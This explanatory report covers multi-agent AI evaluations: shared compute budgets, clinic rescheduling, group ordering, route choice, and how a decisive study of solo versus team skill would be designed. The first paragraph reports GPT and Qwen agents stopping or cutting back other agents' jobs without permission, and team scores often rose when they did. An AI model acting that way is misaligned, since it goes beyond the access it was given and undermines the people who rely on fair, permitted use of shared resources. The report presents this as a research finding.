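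In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team of separate agents achieved 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Many agents in large teams did nothing. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or cut back one another's jobs without permission several times per run. Teams usually scored higher in runs where this happened, so a good group result did not always mean that members treated one another well.

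Another setting was a fully booked clinic that had to fit in urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced. The table shows how often this succeeded when the facts about each patient arrived over several calls.

| Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per caller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 76.3% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.2% | 44.9% |
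| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first of the five models when working alone but third in a team. The rank correlation between solo and team scores is 0.7, so a model's solo score is some guide to its team score. With only five models, though, a correlation that high could easily arise by chance, and the models did not all use the same reasoning settings. When each patient's facts arrived in a single call, Sol's team succeeded 92.8% of the time, close to the 96.8% of its single agent. The team's main difficulty therefore seems to have been combining information that different agents received.

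Poor social skill doesn't explain the whole gap. The single agent saw everyone's requests and had no teammates to conflict with, so even excellent teammates might have done worse. Some failures also had simple remedies. Opus 5's teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3% across all the clinic scenarios, above the single agent's 84.3%, when they were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. In a third setting, personal assistants often placed a group order before reading a message about what someone wanted. Making them read their messages first fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% for retrying alone.

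Equal agents can also fail because they are too similar. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave groups of 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take. When the tip came with a one-sentence warning that others might follow it, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other almost empty. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

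Each agent may have guessed sensibly about the others, but the guesses were useless once everyone made the same one. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a partial remedy for groups of nine agents that share a resource. Giving each agent a different number raised average completions from 6.00 to 7.25 for the model Sol, while giving all nine the same number lowered them to 5.12. A Gemini model also did better with different numbers, but Haiku made the same choice in every condition. Similarity hinders copies when they need to make different choices, although it helps them cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

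### What a decisive study would need

A decisive study would measure many agents on tasks that involve no other agents, then match each with opponents who had the same general score. If an agent won, say, 65% of its games against a range of these opponents, across many unfamiliar games, it would have a skill that the general score didn't measure. Matching opponents by their results in the games themselves would hide such a skill, because every agent would then win about half the time.

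The opponents would need to remember earlier rounds and learn from them. Each agent should also play the same games against a source of moves that does not react to what the agent plays. In matching pennies, it could play 1,000 rounds against a prewritten sequence with a hidden pattern and 1,000 against a learning opponent. An agent that did well in the first match and badly in the second would be good at finding patterns but bad at hiding its own.

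Cooperation would need separate tests that pair agents from different developers, so that they aren't just working with copies of themselves. The study should report each agent's own reward separately from the group's total, because an agent that takes over others' work can raise the total while lowering someone else's reward. It could also check which skills each game requires. For *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), 15 researchers rated games on six demands, including planning and reasoning about other minds, to profile each model's strengths.

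Testing only a few agents also leaves the correlation uncertain. If 12 independent agents showed a correlation of 0.64 between general ability and success with peers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.89. With 100 agents, the range would be about 0.51 to 0.74. A hundred independent language models would be hard to find, since many share developers, training data or a base model. People are much easier to recruit in large numbers, but the link between solving problems alone and dealing with peers might differ between people and language models.
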